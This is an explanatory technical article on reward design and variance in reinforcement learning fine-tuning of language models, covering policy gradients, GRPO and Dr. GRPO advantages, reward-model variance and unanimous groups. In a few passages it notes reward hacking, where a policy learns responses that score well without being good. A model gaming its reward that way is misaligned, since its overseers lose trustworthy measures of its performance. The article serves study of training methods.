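# Reward design and variance in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

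## How a reward becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning trains a language model on its own responses. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and a program or a second model gives each response a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with higher rewards become more likely. This method comes after pretraining on large amounts of text, and often after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. It requires a way to score responses but no examples of good ones.

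The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can easily check the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied it to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Reward design means deciding what earns points and how many. The reward affects the model only through a comparison of the scores of randomly sampled responses, so its effect depends on how much those scores differ and how much of the difference is due to chance.

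Researchers call the model being trained the policy. It defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The response is all the text the policy generates, including its reasoning. The final answer is the part of the response that a program called the checker compares with a reference answer or runs against tests.

### One prompt in one training step

An example prompt is "How many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or by 8? Put the final answer in a box." The correct answer is 24. The policy samples a group of G = 8 responses, which differ because sampling is random. One response subtracts the multiples of 24, which would otherwise be counted twice, and gives 24 in the box. Five omit the subtraction and give 28, and two go wrong in other ways. The checker compares the content of the box in each response with 24, then assigns a reward of 1 to the response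 that matches and 0 to the other seven.

The training algorithm then subtracts a baseline from the reward. The baseline represents how well the policy usually does on this prompt. The result, which may be rescaled, is called the advantage. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

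In practice, a training step covers many prompts. For the model in the AIME result above, DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 steps, each using 32 prompts with 16 responses per prompt, or 512 responses in total.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

Training aims at a high expected reward J, the average of the reward r(x, y) over prompts and over the policy's responses. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises J fastest:

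∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here ∇ is the derivative with respect to all the parameters, and E is the average over prompts and sampled responses. The term ∇ log π(y | x) points in the direction that makes response y more likely, and the reward weights it. The formula follows from the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π, which turns the derivative of a sum over all possible responses into an average that can be estimated from samples. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the reward, so r can come from a text-matching rule, a compiler or another language model.

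The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so log π is a sum over tokens. When the only reward comes at the end, as in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every token of a response gets the same weight. In the example, the update reinforces every sentence of the response that reached 24, including any false starts.

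Subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that b does not depend on the response. For a fixed prompt, with Σ running over all possible responses y:

E[ b ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = b Σ ∇π(y | x)

= b ∇ Σ π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, and the derivative of a constant is zero.

The baseline does change how noisy the update is. Suppose the policy solves a prompt in 90% of its attempts. Without a baseline, correct responses have weight 1 and wrong ones have weight 0, so the average squared weight is 0.9. With b = 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9, and the average squared weight falls to 0.09. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this average equals the variance of the reward plus the squared distance between b and the policy's expected reward on the prompt. By this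 measure, the expected reward is the best baseline. The baseline that minimizes the noise itself also depends on the size of ∇ log π for each response, but most methods ignore this size because it takes a lot of computation.

The expected reward is unknown. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes the second network and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

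Strictly, the group mean breaks the condition above, because it includes the reward of the very response it serves. The consequence is mild. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact relation:

rᵢ − mean(r) = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − bᵢ)

where bᵢ is the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. Since bᵢ does not depend on response i, subtracting the group mean only shrinks the expected update by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

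### GRPO's advantage for a group of eight

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

With right-or-wrong rewards and k correct responses out of G, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. In the example, k = 1, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct response gets 0.875/0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.125/0.331, about −0.38.

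| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 (if all correct) | 0 (if all wrong) |

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so if only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is as large in magnitude as those of the seven wrong responses combined. When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

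Published advantages differ slightly depending on how the standard deviation is calculated. The table uses the population form, which divides the squared deviations by G. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, uses the sample form, which divides by G − 1. For a group with one correct response out of eight, this gives advantages of +2.475 for the correct response and −0.354 for each incorrect one. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so changes how much prompts of different difficulty count in the objective. Its advantages for the same group are +0.875 and −0.125.

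GRPO adds clipping and a KL penalty to the plain policy gradient to limit how far the policy moves. Sampling is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch of responses, and by the later updates the policy differs from the one that generated the batch. GRPO therefore multiplies the advantage by the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. Once that ratio moves beyond a set range around 1 in the direction the advantage favors, clipping removes the token's contribution to the gradient. The KL penalty, which some recipes omit, pulls the policy back toward a reference copy of the model. At the first update after sampling, all the ratios equal 1, so the update is the policy gradient with the advantage in place of the reward, apart from the KL term and, in GRPO's original form, an averaging over the tokens of each response.

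### Kinds of reward

The simplest reward is binary correctness, which is 1 if the response contains the right final answer and 0 otherwise. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used this rule for mathematics. Koyluoglu used the equivalent for a code task, with a reward of 1 for a program that passes every test.

A graded score can take intermediate values, such as the fraction of tests a program passes. DeepSeek-AI used one to stop a model from mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning. They added the share of words in the target language to the rest of the reward. The reasoning became easier to read, but the model did slightly worse at its tasks.

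Format rewards depend only on a response's layout. In the same work, the policy earned one by placing its reasoning between designated tags, and this reward had the same weight in the total as the reward for correct answers. Layout also matters without a format reward, because a checker that extracts only boxed answers will miss an answer outside a box.

Many tasks have no reference answer, so their rewards can come from a learned reward model, a network that predicts a score from past judgments. To score helpfulness, DeepSeek-AI trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses, with another language model choosing the better response in each pair. The company did not use such models for reasoning tasks, because over long training runs a policy can learn to produce responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. In the final stage of training, it used preference-based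 rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

A judge is a language model that reads the response and scores it directly, so any mistake it makes carries into the reward. It often scores against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) use a judge for medical questions that decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. With weights of +5, +3 and −4, where the negative weight marks a fault, a response that meets only the first criterion and commits the fault scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

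### Four quantities called variance

Papers on this kind of training use the word "variance" for at least four quantities, and a method that improves one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

**Reward spread** is the standard deviation of the rewards over the policy's responses to one prompt, or over one group. For binary rewards it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a response to the prompt earns the reward. It peaks at 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time. A designer wants it large because the policy learns only from reward differences within the group. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts into six equal buckets by reward variance and measured the gradient from each. The part of the gradient from the rewards grew steadily with variance, while the part from the KL term and a similar regularizer stayed flat, so those terms dominated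 the update on prompts with little spread. Such prompts are common. Koyluoglu found that an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model got either none or all of its eight attempts right on 51.4% of a pool of 37,970 mathematics problems.

**Gradient noise** is the random difference between the update from a sample of responses and the update that all possible responses would give. Zeng and colleagues measure it as the expected squared distance between the two. If the policy's true success rate in the divisibility example is 1/8, about a third of all groups of eight will contain no correct response and provide no training signal. Many of the rest will contain exactly one, and its accidental wording and layout will receive the full +2.65 along with its method. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) explains that rare successes make GRPO noisy because the comparison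 includes very few correct responses, often only one. Designers want this noise to be small because noisy updates partly cancel out only over many steps, which takes computing time.

**Scoring noise** is error in the reward itself. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the observed reward as the intended reward plus a random error and derives how often the error flips the sign of an advantage. If the error is as large as the spread of the intended rewards, a response one standard deviation above the mean of a group of eight gets a negative advantage about one time in seven. Similarly, if a checker wrongly rejects one of four correct responses in a group of eight, that response's advantage drops from +1 to −0.77, and training discourages it. More generally, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that wrong verdicts narrow the average gap in advantage between good and bad responses.

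Scoring noise also inflates the measured reward spread. A reward decided by fair coin flips has the largest spread possible for a binary reward, but its expected update is zero because it does not depend on the response, which is also why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. A designer therefore wants spread that comes from real differences between responses.

**Repeated runs** of the same training recipe on the same model can give different results when the random seeds differ. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent three times from one starting point and got success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), the average scores of three near-identical runs differed by about 1.6 to 2.0 points, and much of the variation on single benchmarks came from the limited number of test tasks. Verma (2026) reports in *What Broke & Why*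 that a ranking based on 36 test samples changed when the evaluation was expanded to 500.

Differences of this size can hide the effect of a reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning on a measure of behavioral dependence, using three seeds for each. The two averages differed by about 0.06, while the three accuracy runs ranged from −0.070 to +0.110. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the usual formula for comparing two averages (5% significance, 80% power) gives about 16 runs of each method to confirm a 5-point gain and nearly 100 to confirm a 2-point gain. Few groups can do that many runs, so a designer wants run-to-run differences small enough that a handful of runs can show whether a gain is real.

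Runs also become unstable for reasons unrelated to rewards. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), small numerical differences between the sampling software and the training software were enough to make the training reward fall from 0.574 to 0.255, while a run with matched software reached 0.753.

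## Reward spread and the speed of learning

Training barely changes a policy's behavior on a prompt if all its likely responses earn about the same reward, even if that reward is very low and much better responses exist. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved this for the expected gradient, which is the gradient averaged over all the responses the policy could write, weighted by their probability. Sampling more responses per prompt therefore does not solve the problem, because it reduces noise in the gradient estimate but leaves the expected gradient close to zero.

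### The bound on the gradient

Let V(x) be the policy's expected reward on prompt x, and σ(x) the reward spread on that prompt. For rewards between −1 and 1, the theorem is:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x) · σ(x)^(2/3)

The left side is the length of the gradient, or how fast the expected reward can rise per unit of parameter change. L is the length of a response in tokens, which matters because every token adds a term to the gradient. γ(x) measures how far a small parameter change can move the network's logits, the raw scores it gives each possible next token, at the position where this effect is largest. Neither L nor γ(x) depends on the reward. If the spread on a prompt is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is 100 times smaller.

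The bound does not depend on the expected reward. The same limit applies to a policy whose likely responses all score about −0.9 and to one whose likely responses all score about 0.9, although the first has far more room to improve.

The effect comes from the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. To make a sampled token more likely, the gradient raises that token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. These changes cancel on average over the tokens the policy might sample, so a reward that is the same for every response, like a baseline, has no effect on the expected update. Only differences in reward leave a net change. Each response counts in proportion to its probability, so an excellent response that the policy produces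 once in a million attempts adds almost nothing to the reward spread or the gradient.

The proof splits the responses by whether their rewards are within a distance c of the expected reward. Those within that distance contribute at most 2Lγc to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have total probability at most σ²/c², and they contribute at most 4Lγσ²/c². Setting c = σ^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to σ^(2/3), and their sum is the bound.

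The exponent 2/3 comes from this method of proof. Subtracting V(x) as a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient, and ∇ log π(y | x) has length at most 2Lγ, so the expected gradient also has length at most 2Lγσ. This bound is proportional to σ, and it is always tighter because σ is at most 1.

Adam, the usual optimizer for this kind of training, adjusts each parameter's step size according to the size of recent gradients. This can enlarge a small gradient, but Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch rather than each prompt's contribution separately. If one prompt contributes a gradient of length 1 and another a gradient of length 0.001, the second still has about a thousandth of the first's influence after rescaling. Raising the learning rate has the same limitation. The bound also applies to PPO, since its gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the first update after sampling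 and stays close to it while the policy has moved little.

Supervised fine-tuning pushes the policy toward a given example instead of comparing the policy's own responses, and the push is strong when the example has a low probability. For a simplified linear classifier, Razin and colleagues compared how long each method takes to make the correct label the most likely one. The time for reinforcement learning grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the initial reward spread, while the time for supervised fine-tuning grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/σ. When σ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, 1/σ² grows a hundredfold, while the logarithm only doubles.

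### Early experiments and the supervised warm-up

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction with PPO on the seven text-generation datasets of the GRUE benchmark. They used GPT-2 for two datasets and T5-base for the other five, both very small by current standards. In three datasets, NarrativeQA (questions about a passage), ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given words), many prompts had low average reward and almost no spread. The pretrained model often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so its responses all scored about equally badly.

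On NarrativeQA, where the reward measures word overlap with a reference answer, reinforcement learning barely changed the average training reward, which went from 0.110 to 0.102. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.493. The two methods did about equally well on the movie-review dataset IMDB, which had few problematic prompts. Reinforcement learning raised the reward there from 0.831 to 0.890, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.880. A prompt's initial reward spread also predicted how much reinforcement learning would change its reward. On NarrativeQA the correlation was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

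These results alone could mean that the policy never sampled a good response. To rule this out, the researchers built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the expected gradient exactly. They first trained networks to divide their probability among several labels for each example, then rewarded only one label. For a tenth of the examples, the rewarded label was not among those the network had learned, so nearly all its likely answers earned −1. Reinforcement learning made very slow progress on these examples even with exact gradients, but did well on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning quickly learned both kinds of example. The results were the same when the low-spread examples started with a fairly high expected reward of 0.5.

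The researchers also tried three common remedies on NarrativeQA. They raised the learning rate, raised the temperature (which makes sampling more random), and added an entropy bonus (which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random).

| Training on NarrativeQA | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10 to 1,000 times higher | 0.012 to 0.053 |
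| Temperature 1.5 to 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.044 to 0.077 |
| Entropy bonus with weight 0.01 to 1 | 0.011 to 0.080 |
| Supervised fine-tuning first, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

None of the three helped. A higher temperature and the entropy bonus make responses more varied, but there are so many possible texts that random variation rarely produces a better answer. After a supervised warm-up, some of the policy's responses attempt the task, and their rewards differ.

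If this explains the benefit, a short warm-up should be enough. Razin and colleagues used 1% of the labeled inputs and 40% of the supervised training steps, and on some datasets reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full supervised phase. They did not test large models or rewards learned from human preferences.

Stronger pretrained models may not need a warm-up. DeepSeek-AI skipped it, but its pretrained model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so training did not start with every response failing. Prompts without reward spread are still common in current training, however. *EP-GRPO* (2026) analyzes a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with eight responses per group. The rewards in a group had no spread in 58.8% of the run's 16,882 steps, and this share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late.

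Long documents create another version of the problem. *LongRLVR* (2026) models a policy that selects passages from a document and earns a reward only for the final answer. The gradient for selecting a needed passage is s(1 − s) times the increase in expected reward from including it, where s is the probability of selecting it. Suppose an answer requires three passages, and the policy selects each independently with probability 0.1. Each passage helps only if the other two are selected too, which happens 1% of the time. The gradient is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0009, a hundredth of what it would be if the answer required only that passage.

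### Accurate reward models with little spread

With a learned reward model, the spread depends on how far apart the model scores the policy's responses. Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs ranked correctly, which ignores the size of the differences in score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*

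As an example, suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt with equal probability, and two reward models score them:

| | True quality | Reward from model A | Reward from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.9 | 0.503 | 0.9 |
| Response 2 | 0.6 | 0.502 | 0.2 |
| Response 3 | 0.3 | 0.501 | 0.3 |
| Response 4 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.4 |
| Pairs in the correct order | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Reward spread | | 0.0011 | 0.27 |

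Model A ranks every pair of responses correctly, while model B gets half the pairs wrong. If each response has its own adjustable logit, the exact policy gradient initially raises the true quality 140 times faster with model B than with model A. Model B misranks the three worse responses, but it clearly separates the best one from the rest.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial average reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof shows that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly during training, which a small initial gradient alone would not guarantee.

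In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing high-quality reward model as the "true" reward in place of human judgment. They trained five other reward models on its rankings, then made a sixth by multiplying the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The sixth model still ranked every pair correctly but led to much slower progress than less accurate models. This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because shrinking the rewards this much nearly removes half of the prompts from training.

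During roughly the first pass through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the unmodified true reward itself. The true reward had a variance of 0.256 on the policy's responses, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five learned models, after the researchers put all of them on the same overall scale. The advantage was temporary; with longer training on a learned model, the true reward leveled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking.

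Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after half a pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. Six models are few for such estimates, and in three other setups with a smaller policy, the correlation between variance and the gain was only 0.26 to 0.41.

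The best reward model also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate two kinds of response very well, but this has no effect if the policy almost always writes the same kind. Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four publicly available reward models and measured the gain in true reward:

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned by the researchers | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
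|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

The best reward model was different for each policy, although its lead with Pythia-1B was smaller than the variation between runs. In a repeat of the experiment with GRPO, the four reward models gave nearly equal results for the second policy.

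### When more spread does not help

The same experiment shows that a large spread is not enough, because it speeds up learning of whatever the reward measures, including its mistakes. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and the largest increase in its own score, but it was also the least accurate and never gave the largest true gain. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the best result.

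Spread can also come from scoring noise, for instance when a judge gives the same response different scores. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that random reward errors that average zero leave the expected gradient unchanged if they are independent of what the policy does. However, the errors raise the upper limit on gradient noise in proportion to their variance.

Multiplying small rewards by a large number increases the spread too, but is not a reliable remedy. Razin and colleagues point out that this scaling also amplifies the noise in the sampled gradient, and it did not change their results in preliminary tests. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) proposes a more elaborate way to adjust the rewards to increase their variance.

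*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) observes that common image reward models give nearly equal scores to different images for the same prompt. Dividing by the small spread in these scores turns meaningless differences into large advantages, and the scores then keep rising while the images get worse.

Very large spread can also make training unstable. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) considers a policy that should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds a target t. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1 at t = 0.5 but 99 at t = 0.99. Without division by the group's standard deviation, groups with a high target can dominate the update. Multiplying the rewards by 1 − t changes them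 to 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one. The policy should still answer in exactly the same cases, but the penalty never exceeds 1.

A mediocre response can also delay learning when the initial spread is large. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified policy in which each response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has probability 0.001, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has probability 0.1, and all others earn −1. At first, the mediocre response's logit grows about 90 times faster than the best one's. As the policy concentrates on the mediocre response, the spread shrinks and learning stalls. The researchers proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long, and that giving the mediocre response a low reward can avoid it.

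Some ranking errors are harmless or even useful, which makes reward models hard to evaluate in advance. Shang and colleagues trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models. They adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors in which the worse response still scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the true gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain remained below 0.4.

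*RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that a reward model needs high benchmark accuracy to produce good training results, but that high accuracy does not guarantee them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and got the best chat results with the largest. With the smallest, scores tended to rise through longer responses. A higher benchmark score did not always lead to a better policy, partly because some reward models were easier to exploit.

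For tasks with checkable answers, there is little evidence that an inaccurate reward is better than an accurate one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that correct rewards gave the largest improvements in both model families and every task domain it tested. Random rewards still produced some improvement on tasks that suited the model's existing abilities.

Even a correct reward that rises quickly does not guarantee better performance on new problems. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared several ways of selecting training problems and found a correlation of −0.18 between training reward and later test accuracy. Training on one selection ended with a reward of 0.265 but produced the highest score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Training on another reached a reward of 0.775 but produced a lower score on AIME than training on a random selection.

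## Binary rewards and division by the group's standard deviation

When every reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation σ of a group's rewards depends only on k, the number of correct responses out of G: σ = √(k(G − k))/G. GRPO divides the advantages by σ, which changes how much each prompt counts in training. Dr. GRPO omits this division. Researchers disagree about whether dividing by σ helps.

### The standard-deviation identity

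Bay and Yearick reduce the update for one group to a simple product. Let sᵢ = ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) be the score vector of response i. Let s̄₊ be the average score vector of the k correct responses and s̄₋ that of the G − k wrong ones. GRPO's advantage is (G − k)/(Gσ) for a correct response and −k/(Gσ) for a wrong one, so the update is:

g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ sᵢ

= (1/G) [ k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · s̄₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · s̄₋ ]

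= k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

= σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The last step uses σ² = k(G − k)/G². The update moves the policy toward the average correct response and away from the average wrong one, scaled by σ. Without division by the standard deviation, the update is scaled by σ² instead. The identity holds for any model and any group with both correct and wrong responses, but only for the first update after sampling. It omits the KL term and any averaging over the tokens of a response.

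| Correct out of 8 | GRPO multiplier (σ) | Dr. GRPO multiplier (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ratio of the two rows | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Under both rules, an evenly split group has a larger multiplier than a group with one correct response, though dividing by the standard deviation narrows the gap. *What Broke & Why* describes GRPO as putting the most emphasis on groups that are almost decided. This is true of the advantages of single responses but not of the multiplier for the whole group. A lone correct response gets an advantage of +2.65, while a correct response in an evenly split group gets +1.

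The multiplier is also not the full length of the update, because the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋ varies too.

Two other differences complicate comparisons between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. First, their updates differ in overall size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold when one of eight responses is correct, and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Adam largely cancels a change in scale that is the same for all prompts, but not a change in their relative weights. Second, the original GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so a wrong response of 2,000 tokens gets half the penalty per token of one of 1,000. Dr. GRPO also removes this averaging, so comparing the complete algorithms does not isolate the effect of the division.

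### What each rule maximizes

The success rate p is the sum of π(y | x) over all correct responses. Its gradient ∇p is therefore p times the expected score vector of a correct response, which makes that expected vector ∇p/p. By the same argument, the expected score vector of a wrong response is −∇p/(1 − p). The expected difference between the two is:

∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p) = ∇p/(p(1 − p))

In a large group, σ² is close to p(1 − p). Multiplying the difference by σ² gives ∇p, so Dr. GRPO maximizes the average success rate over prompts. Multiplying it by σ gives ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), so large-group GRPO maximizes the average of that function. Statisticians have long used this transformation because it makes the noise in an estimated proportion about the same for every p. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they weight prompts differently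 during training.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a third objective, log p, the log-likelihood of a correct answer. Supervised training of a classifier maximizes the same quantity. Its gradient is ∇p/p, so a prompt with a low success rate gets a very large weight. The objective can be written as a series:

log p = −[ (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + … ]

In the series for log p, each power (1 − p)ʲ is the probability that j attempts all fail. Standard reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, whose gradient is ∇p. With G responses per prompt, the new method's expected update matches the gradient of the first G − 1 terms. More responses therefore bring the objective closer to log p and also reduce noise.

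In code, the method divides the advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If one of eight responses is correct, it gets an advantage of +7 and the wrong responses each get −1. If seven are correct, they each get +0.14 and the wrong response gets −1. The multiplier in the identity becomes (G − k)/G, the share of wrong responses.

The three rules differ in how much a small rise in p counts:

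| Rule | Objective | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin(√p) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Maximum Likelihood RL, very large groups | log p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Maximum Likelihood RL, groups of 8 | | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.05 |

With very large groups, GRPO gives a rise in a prompt's success rate p from 5% to 6% more than twice the weight of a rise from 50% to 51%. It gives the same extra weight to a rise from 95% to 96%, while Maximum Likelihood RL gives extra weight only to hard prompts. These differences are smaller with groups of eight, because most groups for a very hard prompt contain no correct response and add nothing to the update. As p approaches zero, GRPO's weight in groups of eight approaches √7, or about 2.65, instead of growing without limit.

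A prompt with a high weight can still produce a small update, because ∇p is small when p is near 0 or 1. In the simplest case, where a prompt's success rate depends on one adjustable logit, ∇p equals p(1 − p). With very large groups, the expected update at p = 0.05 is 0.05 for Dr. GRPO, 0.22 for GRPO and 0.95 for Maximum Likelihood RL. At p = 0.5, the corresponding values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. Only Maximum Likelihood RL gives a larger expected update on the hard prompt than on the medium one.

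### Easy and hard prompts in Big-Math

The effect of these weights depends on how many prompts are very easy or very hard. Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems, includes each problem's success rate over 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%. Bay and Yearick used the one-logit formulas to calculate how each rule would distribute the total gradient over these problems.

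| Success rate of the problem | Dr. GRPO's share of the gradient | GRPO's share, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% or above 90% | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 22.8% | 17.5% |

The shift is much smaller at practical group sizes. In a simulation with groups of eight, the extreme problems received 14.3% of the gradient under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO.

The simulation trained a separate logit for each of 6,000 artificial prompts over 150 steps. For the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. GRPO's updates are larger at a given learning rate, which may explain part of its lead. The prompts also shared no parameters, so training on one could not help or harm another, whereas in a language model it can.

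### How often a group is unanimous

A group teaches nothing under any of the three rules if all its responses are correct or all are wrong. For G independent responses, the probability of this is:

P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

With groups of eight, the probability that a group is unanimous is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 66% at p = 0.05. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of Big-Math groups would be unanimous at this size. When they drew groups of eight from the recorded attempts instead of using the formula, they got 43%. With groups of 64, the calculated share is still 17%. Trainers can discard unanimous groups or use larger groups, but both require extra sampling.

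*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) shows how groups with identical rewards can prevent learning altogether. A 1-billion-parameter model solved only 0.08% of GSM8K problems when its prompt contained no worked examples. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight have identical rewards, and a run of 200 steps would produce about 40 useful groups out of 6,400. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%.

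At a success rate of 18.3%, the formula gives 80% mixed groups, but Hou's two training runs started with only 72% and 44%. One likely reason is that 18.3% is an average over prompts of different difficulty. If half the prompts have a success rate of 0 and half have 10%, the average is 5%, but 72% of groups of eight are unanimous, compared with the 66% that the formula gives for 5%. The formula should therefore be applied to each prompt's own success rate, because applying it to the average underestimates the share of unanimous groups.

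The mixed groups that remain are not a representative sample of the prompt's responses. At p = 0.05, an average of 15% of responses in mixed groups of eight are correct, three times the true rate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales the resulting bias in the advantages but does not remove it. Over all groups, including the unanimous ones, the average update without division is still 7/8 of ∇p. The bias matters for methods that treat the mixed groups as representative.

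### The case against the division

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective," which introduced Dr. GRPO, calls the extra weight GRPO gives to very easy and very hard prompts a difficulty bias. If the goal is the highest average success rate, a gain of one percentage point should count the same on every prompt, but GRPO counts it more on these prompts. The extra weight is particularly hard to justify on nearly solved prompts because they have little room to improve.

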